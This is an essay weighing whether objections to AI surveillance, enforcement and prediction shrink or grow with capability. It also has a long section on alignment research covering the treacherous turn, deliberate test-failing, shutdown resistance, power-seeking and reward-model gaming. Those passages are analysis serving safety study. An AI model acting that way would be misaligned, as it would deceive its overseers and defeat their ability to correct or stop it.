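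Another reason is that lawmakers expect officers to use discretion, overlooking trivial breaches and genuine emergencies, and leave most of these exceptions out of the law's text. Lisa Shay, Hartzog and colleagues showed how much this discretion matters by giving 52 programmers the speed record of a single car on an hour-long commute and having each write software to issue speeding tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), Hartzog, Gregory Conti, John Nelson and Shay proposed that anyone who automates one stage of enforcement should keep another stage slow. A camera might detect speeding, but an officer would have to approve each ticket. This helps only if the officer really checks, and Ben Green, who studies human oversight of algorithms, has reason to doubt that officers will.

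Better detection also makes many penalties harsher, because lawmakers set them on the assumption that most breaches go unseen. Suppose the fine for a minor offence is 200 and the police detect one breach in 500. Someone who breaks the rule ten times a year pays about one fine every 50 years, or an average of 4 a year. If cameras detect every breach, the same person owes 2,000 a year. The punishment becomes 500 times as severe without any legislature voting for the change.

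### When the law can restore the balance

The simplest reply is that the legislature can now cut the fine to 0.40, which would keep the average cost of a breach the same as before. The new arrangement is arguably fairer too, since the old one charged 200 for one breach in 500 and nothing for the rest.

Lower penalties work well for offences such as illegal parking, where the fine is the whole punishment, but badly where the punishment cannot be divided, as with a criminal record or deportation. A government that collects 500 times as much in fines may also be slow to reduce them. And a smaller fine does not reduce the surveillance, because the cameras still record where everyone has been.

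Courts can respond as well. In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), law professor Orin Kerr argues that American judges have done so for generations. The Supreme Court tightens the rules on searches when a new tool gives the police much more power, and loosens them when a new tool helps criminals, as the car did. Kerr compares judges to drivers who press the accelerator uphill and ease off downhill to keep a steady speed. According to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, he has since called this the court's "adopted methodology", citing *Carpenter* and an earlier decision on searching phones. If Kerr is right, surveillance need not stay easy, because courts can make it harder again by requiring a warrant.

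*Privacy Nicks* replies that current law makes this adjustment impossible, because judges measure privacy by expectations that surveillance itself lowers. That claim is too strong, since the court extended protection in *Jones*, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* even though people had been carrying phones for years. It is more plausible that judges correct large and visible changes but miss gradual ones.

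Kerr thinks courts should usually wait until a technology and its uses have settled, because early rulings are likely to be wrong or to set rules that become outdated. AI may not meet that condition. Chatrie's case was decided seven years after the robbery, and AI models change a great deal in that time. The method works best when the technology is fairly stable and the police use it to gather evidence for trials, since a defendant then has a lawyer and a reason to object. Even so, the trial judge in Chatrie's case let prosecutors use the evidence despite finding the warrant unconstitutional, because the police had acted in good faith. People the police watch but never charge may never learn of it, and the Fourth Amendment does not restrict private companies.

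Legislatures could restore friction more directly by capping how many searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period, as *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes. A cap would hold down N however easy each search became, and it would force the police to choose the cases that matter most.

Defenders of full enforcement also reply that friction leaves officials free to choose whom to punish. If the police catch only one breach in 500, they can concentrate their searches on people they dislike. A speed camera records every speeding car that passes it, including the mayor's. This is a good argument for automation when the cameras cover everyone, the penalty is modest and no official can quietly cancel a ticket.

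A system that detects every breach of the rules can do harm when officials still choose which breaches to prosecute. Selinger and Hartzog warn that the police could use minor infractions as pretexts while secretly monitoring journalists and whistleblowers. An official who wanted to punish a journalist once had to wait for the journalist to break a rule in front of an officer. With a complete record of everyone's breaches, the official can search for one the journalist has already committed.

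## Two views that deny performance is the right test

Some engineers expect accuracy to satisfy the critics, and some critics fear accurate surveillance. Both groups assume that the technology works or soon will. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argued that this assumption is often false, and that many systems companies and governments already use do not work. Other writers, mostly philosophers, hold that some objections would stand whether or not the systems worked.

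### Systems that do not work

Raji and colleagues began with a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. They kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm, and sorted the failures into four classes.

| Class of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The data have no real connection with what the system predicts, or nobody can collect the right data | Software said to detect criminality from a face |
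| Engineering failures | Developers choose a bad design, build it carelessly or leave out safeguards | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, whose developers had to throw out two thirds of their records |
| Post-deployment failures | The system meets conditions its developers did not plan for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face searches |
| Communication failures | Sellers exaggerate or lie about what the product can do | Amazon promoted face matching with thresholds of 80% or 85%, then said police should use 95% or 99% |

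A better model might cope with a blurred photograph, so progress should help with some failures after deployment. But progress can't help with an impossible task. If criminals don't have distinctive faces, the software has nothing to find. Idaho needed clean records and officials willing to overrule the formula, but the people who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results.

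If a product doesn't work, a regulator has little benefit to weigh against its harms, and Raji and colleagues think that ordinary consumer law on deceptive claims can often deal with it. They complain that critics skip checking whether products work. People who audit hiring software, for example, usually check whether it passes enough applicants from each protected group, but rarely whether the applicants it passes turn out to be good at the job.

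Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. For example, a critic may accept a company's claim to advertisers that its software can steer what people buy, and warn that the same software can steer how they vote. Raji and colleagues mention Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy notorious for profiling voters, whose product turned out to be barely better than chance at scoring personalities. The writer Cory Doctorow mocks Meta's version of the pitch as a "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors, as Belshaw recounts in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Vinsel later added that researchers who worry about harm tend to study fashionable new technology instead of the older technologies that are hurting people now, according to Critical Studies of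 Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*.

Vinsel is right that a warning can repeat an advertisement's claims, but examples of exaggerated warnings don't establish that warnings increase sales. Amodei's warning about mass surveillance did advertise what Claude can do, but it was also part of a dispute that led the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic. In any case, who profits from a warning doesn't affect whether it is true.

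### Predicting what people will do

In a 2019 talk, Arvind Narayanan singled out predicting social outcomes as the area where AI fails. He later developed the point with three colleagues in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Wang and colleagues found 47 applications and examined eight closely, including COMPAS, which scores defendants, and tools that score job applicants, borrowers and families suspected of mistreating a child. They list seven flaws that they think undermine developers' claims that these tools are accurate, fair and efficient.

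Better prediction would help with three of the seven objections. The first is that people's futures are hard to predict. Epic, a health software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis and claimed it scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An outside study measured 0.63. The second is that a tool trained in one place may fail in another. Some American courts use a risk score in places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build it, so they detain too many people. The third is that a tool may work worse for some groups than others, though Wang and colleagues add that even a statistically fair tool can entrench old inequalities.

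The remaining four would survive a perfect forecast:

- **The wrong target.** Optum's ImpactPro offers extra care to patients whom it expects to be expensive. Patients with poor access to doctors cost less however ill they are, so a perfect forecast of costs would still pass over them.
- **The decision changes the outcome.** A court that sets higher bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend may make reoffending more likely.
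- **People respond to the score.** A proposed system for allocating kidneys favoured patients who would gain the most years from a transplant. A patient whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of getting one, which weakened the incentive to look after them.
- **Nobody can contest the result cheaply.** A Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and many had no way to correct the data behind the accusation. Proper appeals need staff, and the agency bought the software to save on staff.

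Wang and colleagues conclude that such tools should count as illegitimate unless the developer shows how a particular tool avoids the flaws. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), a much larger group that includes all four of them, have since taken up the difference between predicting an outcome and intervening to change it. Presuming a tool illegitimate seems right when it is new and nobody needs it, but is harder to defend when someone has to make the prediction anyway. A court that drops COMPAS must still decide whom to release, and a judge's guess about reoffending has several of the same flaws.

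### Coercion by a system that was wrong

The objections about power discussed so far mostly concern systems that work well. A government can also coerce people with a system that works badly, as Australia did with Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits.

Australian law based a person's benefit on what they actually earned each fortnight. The tax office had employers' figures, but often only for the whole year. Robodebt's software compared these figures with the income people had declared and flagged any difference for them to explain. If they didn't, it spread the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. The software would assign her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those 13, and calculate that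 she had failed to declare A$13,000.

She then had to prove that she owed nothing. Demands went back up to five years, although the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters, and the debt notices didn't explain how the software had calculated the debt. Many people never saw the first letter because they had moved. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging. The department took the money out of current benefits or sent debt collectors, and it could seize tax refunds. These details come from the royal commission's account, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

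The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, which took the total cost above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

None of this required competence. The department could take people's money because it controlled their payments and had the legal means to collect debts. Automation let it accuse far more people. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year, but from September 2016 the software sent 20,000 notices a week. The errors also made the scheme more frightening, because even someone who had reported every dollar could get a bill.

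Whether an objection concerns errors or power therefore doesn't settle whether it shrinks or grows as systems become more capable. Objections about power grow when using that power depends on getting the answer right, as when the police want to find one dissident in a crowd. But when an accusation is enough to make people pay, an inaccurate system is sufficient, and a more accurate one would benefit most of the people accused.

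An equally harsh scheme that got the sums right might still have been harder to stop. Robodebt's errors gave victims grounds to go to court, and the government gave way in 2019 after its own Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Despite these errors, the scheme ran for about four years, partly because officials hid its weakness. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the ombudsman who investigated the scheme in 2017, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for cabinet.

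Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, and government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014. The department already had a more accurate method, asking employers for the details, but gave it up because it was slow. Better technology would not necessarily have changed that choice.

### After the gains of 2025 and 2026

"It doesn't work" is now false as a general claim about AI. In 2022 Raji and colleagues could cite a Google search that answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do. Four years later, Microsoft's diagnostic system beats general physicians on simulated cases. The 2022 paper also listed fatal crashes of Uber and Tesla cars as AI failures. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers and gives resistance to them as an example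 of standing in the way of progress. Two of the three also wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*.

Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of an intelligent machine "extremely premature", arguing that a system must work before it can work too well. Their argument was reasonable for many products on sale in 2022, but it is a poor reason to ignore the fear now that systems increasingly do work.

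Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but it has no comparable way to check whether a research paper is worth publishing. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. These are first results, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. The gap could also widen while AI improves at both kinds of task.

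The functionality critique is strongest where results are hard to verify, as they are for many official decisions. If a county takes a child into care, nobody finds out whether the child would have been safe at home. The county can't easily tell a good tool from a bad one, so a bad one may stay in use for years. Laboratory tests don't fully solve this, because some faults appear only in real use. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted this about general-purpose models.

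Progress in one kind of AI can also lend undeserved credit to another. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the term covers both programs that predict the shapes of proteins and programs said to spot criminals by their faces, and regards this grouping as part of the marketing. A school that has read about AI's successes in science may be more willing to buy software that predicts which pupils will drop out. But Bender's point applies to sceptics too. If AI is many different things, the failure of a dropout predictor is no evidence about a diagnostic system. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sensibly gives people's statements about AI separate ratings for whether they think it is good or bad, how effective they think it is, and where they think it is heading.

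### Objections that accuracy does not address

The philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts more of Ronald Arkin's case for armed robots than most opponents do. In his 2016 article *Robots and Respect*, he grants that robots might be the more ethical choice in some settings if we looked only at consequences, but he still thinks it wrong to let them choose whom to kill. Following Thomas Nagel, he holds that even in war we owe our enemies a kind of respect. Whoever attacks them must relate to them as persons, and someone must decide that this particular person may be killed. Sparrow argues that a robot cannot relate to anyone in this way, so an army that sends one treats its enemies as pests to be exterminated. His objection concerns enemy soldiers who are legitimate targets, so it applies no matter how well the robot tells them from civilians.

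The obvious objection is that a gunner who shells a position 20 miles away doesn't relate to the people there as persons either. Sparrow accepts much of this objection. His argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a commander's tool, like a shell, then whether using it shows disrespect depends largely on convention, much as it does with the treatment of corpses. He thinks what remains of his argument still justifies a ban.

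This concession makes the objection harder to classify. Greater competence, such as better aim, doesn't affect it. But the more a machine can decide for itself, the less it resembles a shell and the more natural it is to say that the robot did the killing, so on Sparrow's own account the objection gets stronger as capability grows. It could also weaken for reasons unrelated to technology, if people stopped seeing such deaths as degrading.

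In *The Threat of Algocracy*, also from 2016, John Danaher worries about government by algorithm, or "algocracy", in which software structures and constrains the decisions that bind people. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and understand the reasons for them. A system too complicated for anyone to follow may choose better policies and still leave citizens obeying instructions they can't assess. Danaher adapts this from an old argument against rule by experts, which holds that knowing best doesn't by itself give someone the right to rule.

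Danaher's principle applies to any decision people cannot understand, whether it is good or bad. But the threat he describes grows as software improves, because the temptation to hand it public decisions comes when it outperforms officials. By then, insisting on a decision that people can understand may mean accepting a worse one. Danaher considers both resisting such systems and finding ways to live with them, and doubts that either will fully succeed.

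Seth Lazar, another philosopher, offers a more general test of the power that people exercise through AI. He asks what it is used for, how it is exercised, and who exercises it. A good purpose is not enough if the procedure is unfair or the person in charge has no right to be. Recovering overpaid benefits is a reasonable purpose, but Robodebt's procedure was unfair because people had to disprove debts that nobody had explained to them. Officials also lacked the authority for it, since Parliament had tied benefits to actual fortnightly income and they replaced that rule without asking Parliament to change it.

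Accuracy bears mainly on whether a system achieves its purpose. Some people on benefits earned the same amount every fortnight. If one of them had under-reported that income, averaging could produce the right debt, but the department would still have had no evidence that the debt was right.

### Would you withdraw the objection if the system were perfect?

A useful question for anyone who objects to a use of AI is whether they would withdraw the objection if the system were perfect, meaning that it never made a mistake at its assigned task. If they would, the objection is shrinking. If they would not, the next question is whether the perfect system would be worse than today's. If it would be worse, the objection is growing, and if it would be just as bad, the objection is constant.

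People who appeal to dignity may or may not drop their objection as machines improve. Sparrow would still object to a perfect robot. Someone who says it is undignified for a machine to reject job applicants may mean that the machine is too crude to see what is good about them, and would then accept a more perceptive one. An objection that stays equally strong can also be outweighed. If armed robots spared ten civilians in a war, respect for enemy soldiers might be reason enough to forbid them. If they spared 100,000, Sparrow's supporters would have to say whether respect is an absolute limit or one consideration among others.

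Objections based on consent usually remain however well a system performs. A surgeon who operates on a patient against the patient's will does wrong even if the operation succeeds. But some people refuse because of risk. A patient who won't let a machine read a scan because machines make mistakes may agree once the machines stop making them.

The right to an explanation gives different answers depending on what the explanation is for, a point that Raji and colleagues touch on:

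- Someone who wants to find a mistake in a decision would not need the explanation if there were never any mistakes.
- A rejected borrower who wants to know what to change before applying again gets nothing useful from a model that doesn't work. This reason for explanations gets stronger as models improve.
- A citizen may want to check that officials are using their power lawfully and for the purpose they claim. Lazar's argument supports this third kind of explanation, and it applies equally to good and bad systems.

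The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. An agency whose software never erred could drop the measures that exist to catch errors, but it would still owe the public an account of the rules it applied.

### How a constant objection adds up

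Suppose every Robodebt notice had been correct but still unexplained. At the old pace of 20,000 files a year, 20,000 people a year would have had grounds to complain about the missing explanation. At 20,000 files a week, more than a million people a year would have had the same complaint, though each complaint would have been no stronger or weaker than before.

A defender of automation can reply that this is a fact about scale, not competence. A department that hired 52 times as many clerks, each sending unexplained letters, would wrong just as many people. The reply is correct, so a growing number of people wronged counts against better software only where the improvement causes people to use it more. Selinger and Hartzog expect this to happen with face recognition. With Robodebt, the government instead expanded its checks by switching to a cheaper, less accurate method.

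Scale can also make each decision worse for the person affected. Automated screening companies supply reports on would-be tenants to an estimated nine in ten American landlords, according to a news investigation quoted by Raji and colleagues. One such report gave Davone Jackson an arrest record he did not have, and he spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. Another tenant's report might be accurate but mention a 20-year-old arrest. If one landlord turns that tenant away without explanation, the tenant can try another, but if nearly all landlords rely on similar reports, the next one will probably refuse too. More accurate reports would have helped Jackson, but this tenant needs a rule on how long landlords may hold an old arrest against someone.

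## The alignment argument that capability turns from a protection into a danger

In the cases so far, the harm came from people using software or from software failing at its task. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, also worry that a system may itself pursue goals, or behave in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. This is called *misalignment*. A more capable system would pursue such goals more effectively, even if its owner meant well.

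### When smarter stops meaning safer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tells the best-known version of the story in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In it, companies and armies put AI into trains, cars, household robots and weapons. It mostly works, but a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame poor judgment by the software. Some people call for regulation, while others want smarter systems that make fewer such mistakes. As the systems get smarter, cars crash less and drones kill fewer bystanders. People conclude from good data that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

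A team then builds a system with general intelligence and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. The system behaves well, and its behavior improves as the team makes it smarter. Remaining critics have a weak case, because earlier alarmists were wrong and the test results are excellent. The researchers let the system out, and disaster follows.

The tests missed the danger because a system with the wrong goals does better by cooperating while people can still stop it. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating without warning and starts reshaping the world to suit its own goals, a change Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*.

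The change could be sudden. Suppose, for illustration, that cooperating gets such a system 10 units of whatever it is pursuing. Seizing control would get it 100, but if the attempt fails, its operators shut it down and it gets nothing. Defecting then has the higher expected value only if the chance of success is above 10%. The system would cooperate at a 1% or 9% chance and defect at 11%. Until its chance passes 10%, it may act just like a system with the right goals.

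A treacherous turn can happen without deception. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Early tests could not have uncovered this plan, because it did not exist yet.

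This is a turning objection. Improvement makes the system safer while the main danger is bad judgment, but more dangerous once the main danger is that the system could get its way against human opposition. In the earlier example of police cameras, anyone could have followed the rise and fall by counting errors, but here the record may not show that a turn is coming. The objection applies only to systems with the wrong goals, so its weight depends on how likely developers are to build one.

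### A wrong objective pursued well

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks AI systems are very likely to pursue goals that differ from what people want, given how they usually work. *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) describes a "standard model" of AI in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so developers use a *proxy objective*, a measurable goal that stands in for what they want. Social media companies, for example, wanted to show people things they liked, so they trained their software to maximize clicks. Russell believes the software learned to change people's preferences so that they would click more.

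A proxy objective that does little harm in a weak system may be disastrous in a strong one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test millions of possible drugs. A weaker system with the same objective could only read the research and suggest compounds to try.

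Russell concludes that catastrophe requires only "a highly competent machine" and people who can't fully specify what they want. In his argument, the machine doesn't have to hide anything or change its behaviour at a particular moment. The objection can therefore grow steadily, as each gain in competence adds to the harm caused by what the objective leaves out.

### Why many goals might favour power

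The argument also needs a reason to expect that a system with odd goals would come into conflict with people, rather than just do odd things. The usual reason is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. Money, computers and continued operation are useful whether a system's goal is to cure cancer or make paperclips. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell argues that a superintelligent machine would prevent people from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve its objective while it is off.

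Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this in 2021, which Thorstad explains. In effect, they count the goals that would lead a system to avoid shutdown. Suppose a system can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places and stay in either. These three outcomes can be ranked in six orders, each representing a possible goal. Shutdown comes first in two of the orders, so a patient system would avoid it under the other four, or two thirds of possible goals. If the room had 99 places, the system would avoid shutdown under 99% of possible goals.

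Thorstad doubts that this tells us much about real systems. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the system only counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting, most goals now favour Dreamland. Either engineers have an easy way to make systems harmless, or counting possible goals is a poor guide to what a system will do. The second conclusion seems logically right to me, since developers don't pick goals at random.

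Thorstad also separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would be useful to a system, that the system would pursue it, and that it would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He would find money useful, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but no threat to anyone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly finds that the argument that instrumental convergence would lead systems to resist shutdown needs substantial extra assumptions.

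These criticisms defeat the claim that almost any goal leads to catastrophe, but not the narrower claim that a system whose goals give little weight to human interests would have reason to take power if it could. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but argues that it may predict little unless we know an agent's goals, and that it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If so, the case for expecting power-seeking gets stronger as systems become more capable, as Bostrom's story requires.

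### Choosing by a proxy

Russell's argument suggests that pursuing a flawed objective harder eventually makes things worse. Whether it does depends on the kind of flaw, as a simple model can show.

Suppose every option has a true value V, but the system can measure only a proxy score U = V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system examines some number of options and picks the one with the highest score. A more capable system can examine more options.

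The scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Since V and X vary equally, on average half of that score, about 1.77, is true value and the other half is lucky error.

| Options examined | Winner's average score, normal errors | Winner's average true value, normal errors | Winner's average true value, rare huge errors |
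|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With normal errors, the score exceeds the true value by 1.77 at 100 options and by 2.72 at 10,000. But the true value also rises, so users are better off with the more capable system.

The last column uses a different kind of error. Scores are exactly right except for one option in 1,000, which has a flaw that inflates its score by a huge amount, and some flaws are far bigger than others. With 100 options, there is a 90% chance that none is flawed, in which case the system picks the best one. With 10,000, about ten are flawed, and the system almost certainly picks the one with the biggest flaw. On average, that option's true value is no better than that of an option picked at random.

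Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general results of this kind. They considered accepting only options that score above a threshold, then raising it. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, which makes huge errors much more common than under a bell curve. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted options eventually returns to the average for all options. If the errors are independent and light-tailed enough, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit. So whether the objection grows can depend on how heavy-tailed the errors are.

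Heavy-tailed errors can also defeat a common safeguard. Developers often train language models to score well on a learned measure of human approval, with a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. A model could raise its average score by 10 points by giving an answer overrated by 100 points one time in ten, or one overrated by 10 million points one time in a million. If errors are heavy-tailed, the rarer kind of answer can raise the score with almost no penalty, while the model's answers remain hardly more useful than before. Capping the score prevents this, but a share-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing larger.

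The independence assumption probably fails in practice. If a proxy is right on average at every level of true value but its errors affect only ordinary options, the very highest scores will mostly go to ordinary options with large positive errors, even though the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the two reward models they tested, and suspect that dependence explains why earlier researchers saw quality fall when they optimized too hard.

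### Whether good behaviour can count as evidence

If a system with the wrong goals would behave well under test, passing the test seems to prove little. The philosopher John Danaher thinks this has troubling implications. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, he compares Bostrom's reasoning with a defence of belief in God. Critics of religion point to suffering that seems pointless, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, and infer that it probably is pointless. "Sceptical theists" reply that people know too little to judge what reasons God might have. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't infer good intentions from seemingly good behaviour, because an intelligent system could plan further ahead than we can follow.

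Bostrom also says that a system might deliberately fail tests to hide its abilities. Danaher points out that a dangerous system might then already exist, and that IBM's quiz-playing Watson might be one. One response is to dismiss Bostrom's idea as absurd, just as people rightly ignore in daily life David Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. The other is that Bostrom is right, in which case we should be far more worried than he is and shut down AI research. Danaher does not choose between them.

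Bostrom's doubt is more specific than Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He argues that a system with the wrong goals may behave well in tests to gain our trust, which applies only to systems that can recognize a test and plan around it. Suppose one system in ten has the wrong goals, and systems with the right goals always pass. If a system with the wrong goals is too simple to hide them and passes only 20% of the time, a pass cuts the probability of wrong goals from 10% to about 2%. If it is capable enough to pass 99% of the time, a pass cuts the probability only to 9.9%.

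Good behaviour is therefore useful evidence about a weak system, but it becomes less useful as systems get better at passing tests for the wrong reasons. Developers can look for evidence that is harder to fake, for instance by inspecting a system's internal workings. Bostrom thinks a sufficiently intelligent system might disguise those too, but that assumes more about what it can do.

### Understanding what people want

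The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell replies that the program might understand this and carry on, because those problems don't count in its objective. He notes that making a self-driving car a better driver won't stop it from going to addresses divisible by 17.

Russell's reply is convincing for a machine with a fixed, hand-written objective. Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will need to be given goals in this form, since language models already understand instructions and morality well. He gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the cancer task and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is evidence that it can tell what people would object to, but weaker evidence of how it would act if it had the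 power.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that a system that better predicts the consequences of its actions can avoid more accidents. But they also argue that intelligence alone does not guarantee good conduct, because an agent can be knowledgeable and rigorous without being honest or kind.

In the proxy model, better understanding helps if it makes the score more accurate. Halving the standard deviation of the normal errors raises the expected true value of the highest-scoring of 10,000 options from 2.72 to about 3.45, and shrinks the expected gap between its score and its true value from 2.72 to 0.86. If the system uses its understanding only to find more options, the errors stay as large as before.

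Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from how people behave. If someone reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the machine was about to do something unwanted, which gives it a reason to let them press the switch. UC San Diego quotes Russell as saying that with this design, "the better the AI, the better the outcome". If so, the objection would shrink as machines become more capable. But the design has unsolved problems. A machine that assumed people always act rationally would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. It might also be easier for a machine to change people's preferences than to satisfy them.

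### Smarter but less coherent

A treacherous turn requires a system to pursue the same goal consistently, perhaps for years. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, suggested that this consistency tends to decline as intelligence increases, which he called the "hot mess" theory. He argued that people are very intelligent yet pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves.

To test it, he recruited 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organizations. Five ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed set of goals explained each entity's behaviour. Within each category (living creatures, organizations and AI models), entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent.

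Sohl-Dickstein presented this as a pilot study of opinions. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. They may also have mistaken plans they could not follow for a lack of plans. For example, a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that people don't understand.

Even if the pattern is real, a less coherent system can be more dangerous if it is also more capable. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. A system with 10 units of capability and a share of 90% applies 9 units to its goal, while one with 100 units and a share of 30% applies 30. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the same point about Google, which is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees but far more capable.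 *Notes on "The hot mess theory of AI misalignment"* argues that what matters is how much influence a system has on its surroundings. Humans, for example, have wiped out other species without being especially coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein's theory makes one part of Bostrom's story less likely. An incoherent system would misbehave at every stage of development, so people would have warning, and its failures would look more like industrial accidents than a planned takeover. He also proposed watching for intelligence and coherence beginning to rise together, which would make the more frightening kind of misalignment more plausible. He has since studied the question in AI models with Hägele, Gema and colleagues in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026).

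## Facial recognition: whether errors fade and use spreads

Police use of face recognition has attracted most of the objections described so far, and there are good figures for testing them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has measured the software's errors for decades, and British police forces publish how many faces they scan and how many people they arrest. We can use both to check the prediction behind Selinger and Hartzog's call for a ban, that officials will use the software more as it becomes more accurate.

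### Matching one face or searching many

Operators use face recognition in two ways. *One-to-one matching* checks whether two images show the same person, as when a border gate compares a traveller's face with a passport photo. *One-to-many matching* compares one image with a gallery of others, such as mugshots, and reports who, if anyone, matches.

One-to-many matching is harder because every face in the gallery is another chance of a false positive. In one of its one-to-one tests, NIST sets the threshold to allow one false match in every 33,000 comparisons. At that rate, a program that searches by making separate comparisons has a 3% chance of falsely matching someone who isn't in a gallery of 1,000 people. The chance rises to 26% with 10,000 people and 95% with 100,000. Search systems therefore need much stricter thresholds, which make them miss more of the people who are in the gallery.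 NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that some programs search in other ways, so these percentages are only a guide.

The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* lists three kinds of search. In retrospective recognition, police compare an image from a crime scene with photographs of people they have arrested before. In live recognition, a camera compares every passing face with a watchlist. In operator-initiated recognition, an officer takes a phone photo of someone to find out who they are.

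### How far errors have fallen

Between 2020 and 2025, the best error rate fell by a factor of three in NIST's one-to-one test and by a factor of five in a one-to-many test on mugshots, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In the mugshot test, the best program searched a gallery of 1.6 million. It missed a person who was in the gallery about one time in 2,000, and wrongly named somebody about one time in 300 when the person was not in it. NIST has found that errors have halved roughly every two years over several decades. At that rate they would fall by a factor of 5.7 in five years, so the improvement in one-to-many searches has nearly matched the long-term trend.

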